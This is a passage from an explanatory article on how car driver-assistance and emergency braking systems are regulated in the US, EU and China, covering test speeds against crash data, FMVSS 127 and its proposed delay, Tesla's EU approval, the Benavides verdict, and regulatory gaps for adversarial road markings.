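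| Test or crash with a stopped vehicle | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Height of the stopped car in the image when braking must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA and IIHS emergency braking tests | up to 25 mph | 8 m | 280 pixels |
| NHTSA collision warning test | up to 45 mph | 26 m | 87 pixels |
| Euro NCAP test | up to 50 mph | 31 m | 71 pixels |
| Philadelphia crash | 72 mph | 66 m | 34 pixels |
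| San Antonio crash | 75 mph | 72 m | 31 pixels |

The 2022 Mach-E did well in the tests, but this did not guarantee that its system would work on the highway. There, the system has to recognize a car that appears about one eighth as tall in the image as in the 25 mph tests. The NTSB was therefore not surprised that the systems failed to respond in the two crashes.

Test speeds have since gone up. IIHS raised its top test speed to 43 mph in 2025. Euro NCAP's 2024 tests for cruise control include cut-outs at up to 56 mph, but the vehicle that comes into view is moving, while the one in Philadelphia was stationary.

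### The US braking standard

NHTSA went much further in May 2024 with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which will require emergency braking on all new light vehicles:

| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, including a stopped one, at up to 62 mph | Avoid the collision completely |
| Vehicle ahead at 62 to 90.1 mph | Brake before impact, with no required reduction in speed |
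| Pedestrian at up to 45.4 mph | Avoid the collision completely |

According to the NTSB, the requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights. Both BlueCruise crashes happened at speeds where a car only has to start braking, which could still save lives. The NTSB calculates that a car able to stop from 62 mph needs to brake at least 146 feet before the obstacle. A car traveling at 74 mph that started braking at the same distance would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. The NTSB puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at less than 1% at 39 mph, compared with about 76% at 74 mph. But a system that started braking much later would also meet the requirements.

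The standard also includes tests for needless braking. In NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the car drives over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars, and must not brake hard in either case. These are sensible checks for two well-known causes of false alarms, but they cannot show that false alarms occur less than once in 10,000 miles. By the 3/N rule, that would take 30,000 miles of varied driving without a false alarm.

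FMVSS 127 also does not cover cruise control. Ford could comply and still sell a car whose cruise control does not respond to stopped vehicles when driving above 65 mph, although the car's emergency braking would have to.

Carmakers have until September 1, 2029, to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 1, 2031. The public can still comment, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the extension sound final. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, had already described carmakers as in limbo because of litigation and a regulatory freeze.

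NHTSA wants to delay the automatic emergency braking standard because 2025 models still have trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. It is also asking for data on needless braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. NHTSA has a point, because a carmaker that can't yet meet the standard with better perception may be tempted to lower the detection threshold, which would cause more needless braking. But the critics also have a point, because the delay covers the whole standard, including the lower speeds at which the technology works better. NHTSA could instead keep the 2029 date for those speeds and postpone only the hardest tests.

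### US recalls and recommendations

Carmakers in the United States do not need approval before they sell a Level 2 system. They certify that their cars meet federal standards, and no federal standard covers partial automation. NHTSA can act after the cars are on sale if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk.

This approach can change millions of cars through a software update, as the 2023 Autopilot recall did. It can also deal with errors that nobody thought to test for. But NHTSA has to wait for crashes or complaints and then show that a rare error amounts to a defect, which takes time. Its visibility investigation is still open three years after the fatal crash it covers.

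The NTSB can investigate a single crash in more depth but cannot order changes. It found that Ford's speed system had contributed to the Philadelphia crash. The system can read speed limits, but it lets drivers set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above them, and drivers can use BlueCruise without the speed system. The NTSB recommended that Ford set tighter tolerances in new cars, but Ford can decline.

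### European approval before sale

In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval before sale. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, covers driver control assistance systems. It requires driver monitoring, an audit of the carmaker's safety work, and tests on tracks and public roads. Carmakers must also monitor their systems after approval and report safety-critical events.

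Tesla's system does more than the regulation allows, so the company used an exemption for new technology, Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted the system provisional approval in April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* notes that Ford has an approval for hands-free BlueCruise on motorways under the same article. Other countries can recognize a provisional approval, and Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania have recognized Tesla's.

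EU-wide approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system requires a vote of the member states. Germany's transport minister came out in favor in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). Italy's support brought the total to 12 of 27 countries in November, three short of what Tesla needs, according to Prior (2026) in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*. After several delays, the vote could take place on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), which also gives the system's new European name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

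The vote matters to other carmakers too. If the member states agree, the European Commission has to work toward bringing Regulation 171 into line with the approval, according to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026). This worries ETSC because Tesla's system appears to go beyond even the planned expansion of the regulation, as it wrote in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026).

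RDW says the system improves road safety when used correctly. That may be true, but drivers often stop paying attention. Popa reports that RDW has also kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request. So although European regulators can demand evidence before cars go on sale, outsiders see no more of it than they do in the United States. ETSC also wants independent crash investigations in Europe, with public findings.

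Prior approval has let European regulators influence at least one design choice. Tesla's system could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and Sweden had signaled that it might oppose EU-wide recognition because of how the system handled speed limits. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin to 10%. Where the limit is 50 km/h, this lowers the top speed from 75 to 55 km/h and the hard-stopping distance from 28 to 15 meters, so a system that detects a pedestrian late is much more likely to stop in time. Limiting speed is one of the few ways regulators can address perception errors without knowing how often they happen.

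Approval tests are less useful for finding rare errors. A system that fails once in 10,000 miles will probably pass a road test of a few hundred miles. For such errors, Regulation 171 depends on the audit and on carmakers' reports after approval. Like the American reports, these can miss crashes that the carmaker does not hear about.

### China's draft standard

In September 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft mandatory safety standard for "combined driver assistance", its term for Level 2. The standard is planned to take effect in 2027 and covers driver monitoring, track and road tests, and data recording. Since early 2025, Chinese regulators have also required carmakers to file software updates with them before release. These filings could help with the problem of updates restarting the mileage count, because a regulator that knows when the software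 changed can compare crashes before and after, although it still needs the mileage for each version.

### The Benavides verdict

Courts can act when regulators have not. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

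In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation from Tesla and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. Tesla appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $129 million. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

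The jury held Tesla partly responsible even though the driver was not watching the road. A carmaker that has to pay a third of the damages in such cases has a financial reason to improve its driver monitoring and perception software. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal data that it keeps from the public.

But this pressure is slow and unpredictable. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had replaced the software many times by then. The appeal could still reduce or reverse the verdict. Many cases never reach a jury, and a settlement compensates the family without establishing what the software did wrong. ETSC notes that Tesla settled a lawsuit by the daughter of a woman who died after a Tesla in FSD mode hit her in 2023.

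### Who is responsible for a fake lane line

None of these rules was written to address dirty road patches. The closest is UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. It requires carmakers to assess the risks of cyberattacks on each vehicle type, take measures against them, monitor for new attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

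The rules deal mainly with hacking, so they are poorly suited to patches and projected signs, which mislead the system without breaking into the car's computer. A careful carmaker could include these attacks in its risk assessment, since the regulation's list of threats includes interference with sensors. But the regulation does not specify which patches a lane detector has to withstand, and a fixed list would soon be out of date. It would be more practical to require carmakers to attack their own systems before each major update and show the regulator the results.

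In the United States, NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary, and FMVSS 127 has no test for deliberate deception. If a few stickers can make a system steer into oncoming traffic, NHTSA could treat the system as defective, but it would probably need evidence that this is a real danger on public roads, and there is no confirmed case. A victim could sue the carmaker for ignoring published research, but would first have to prove that a mark on the road had fooled the car, and no US rule requires cars to save the camera images that could show this.
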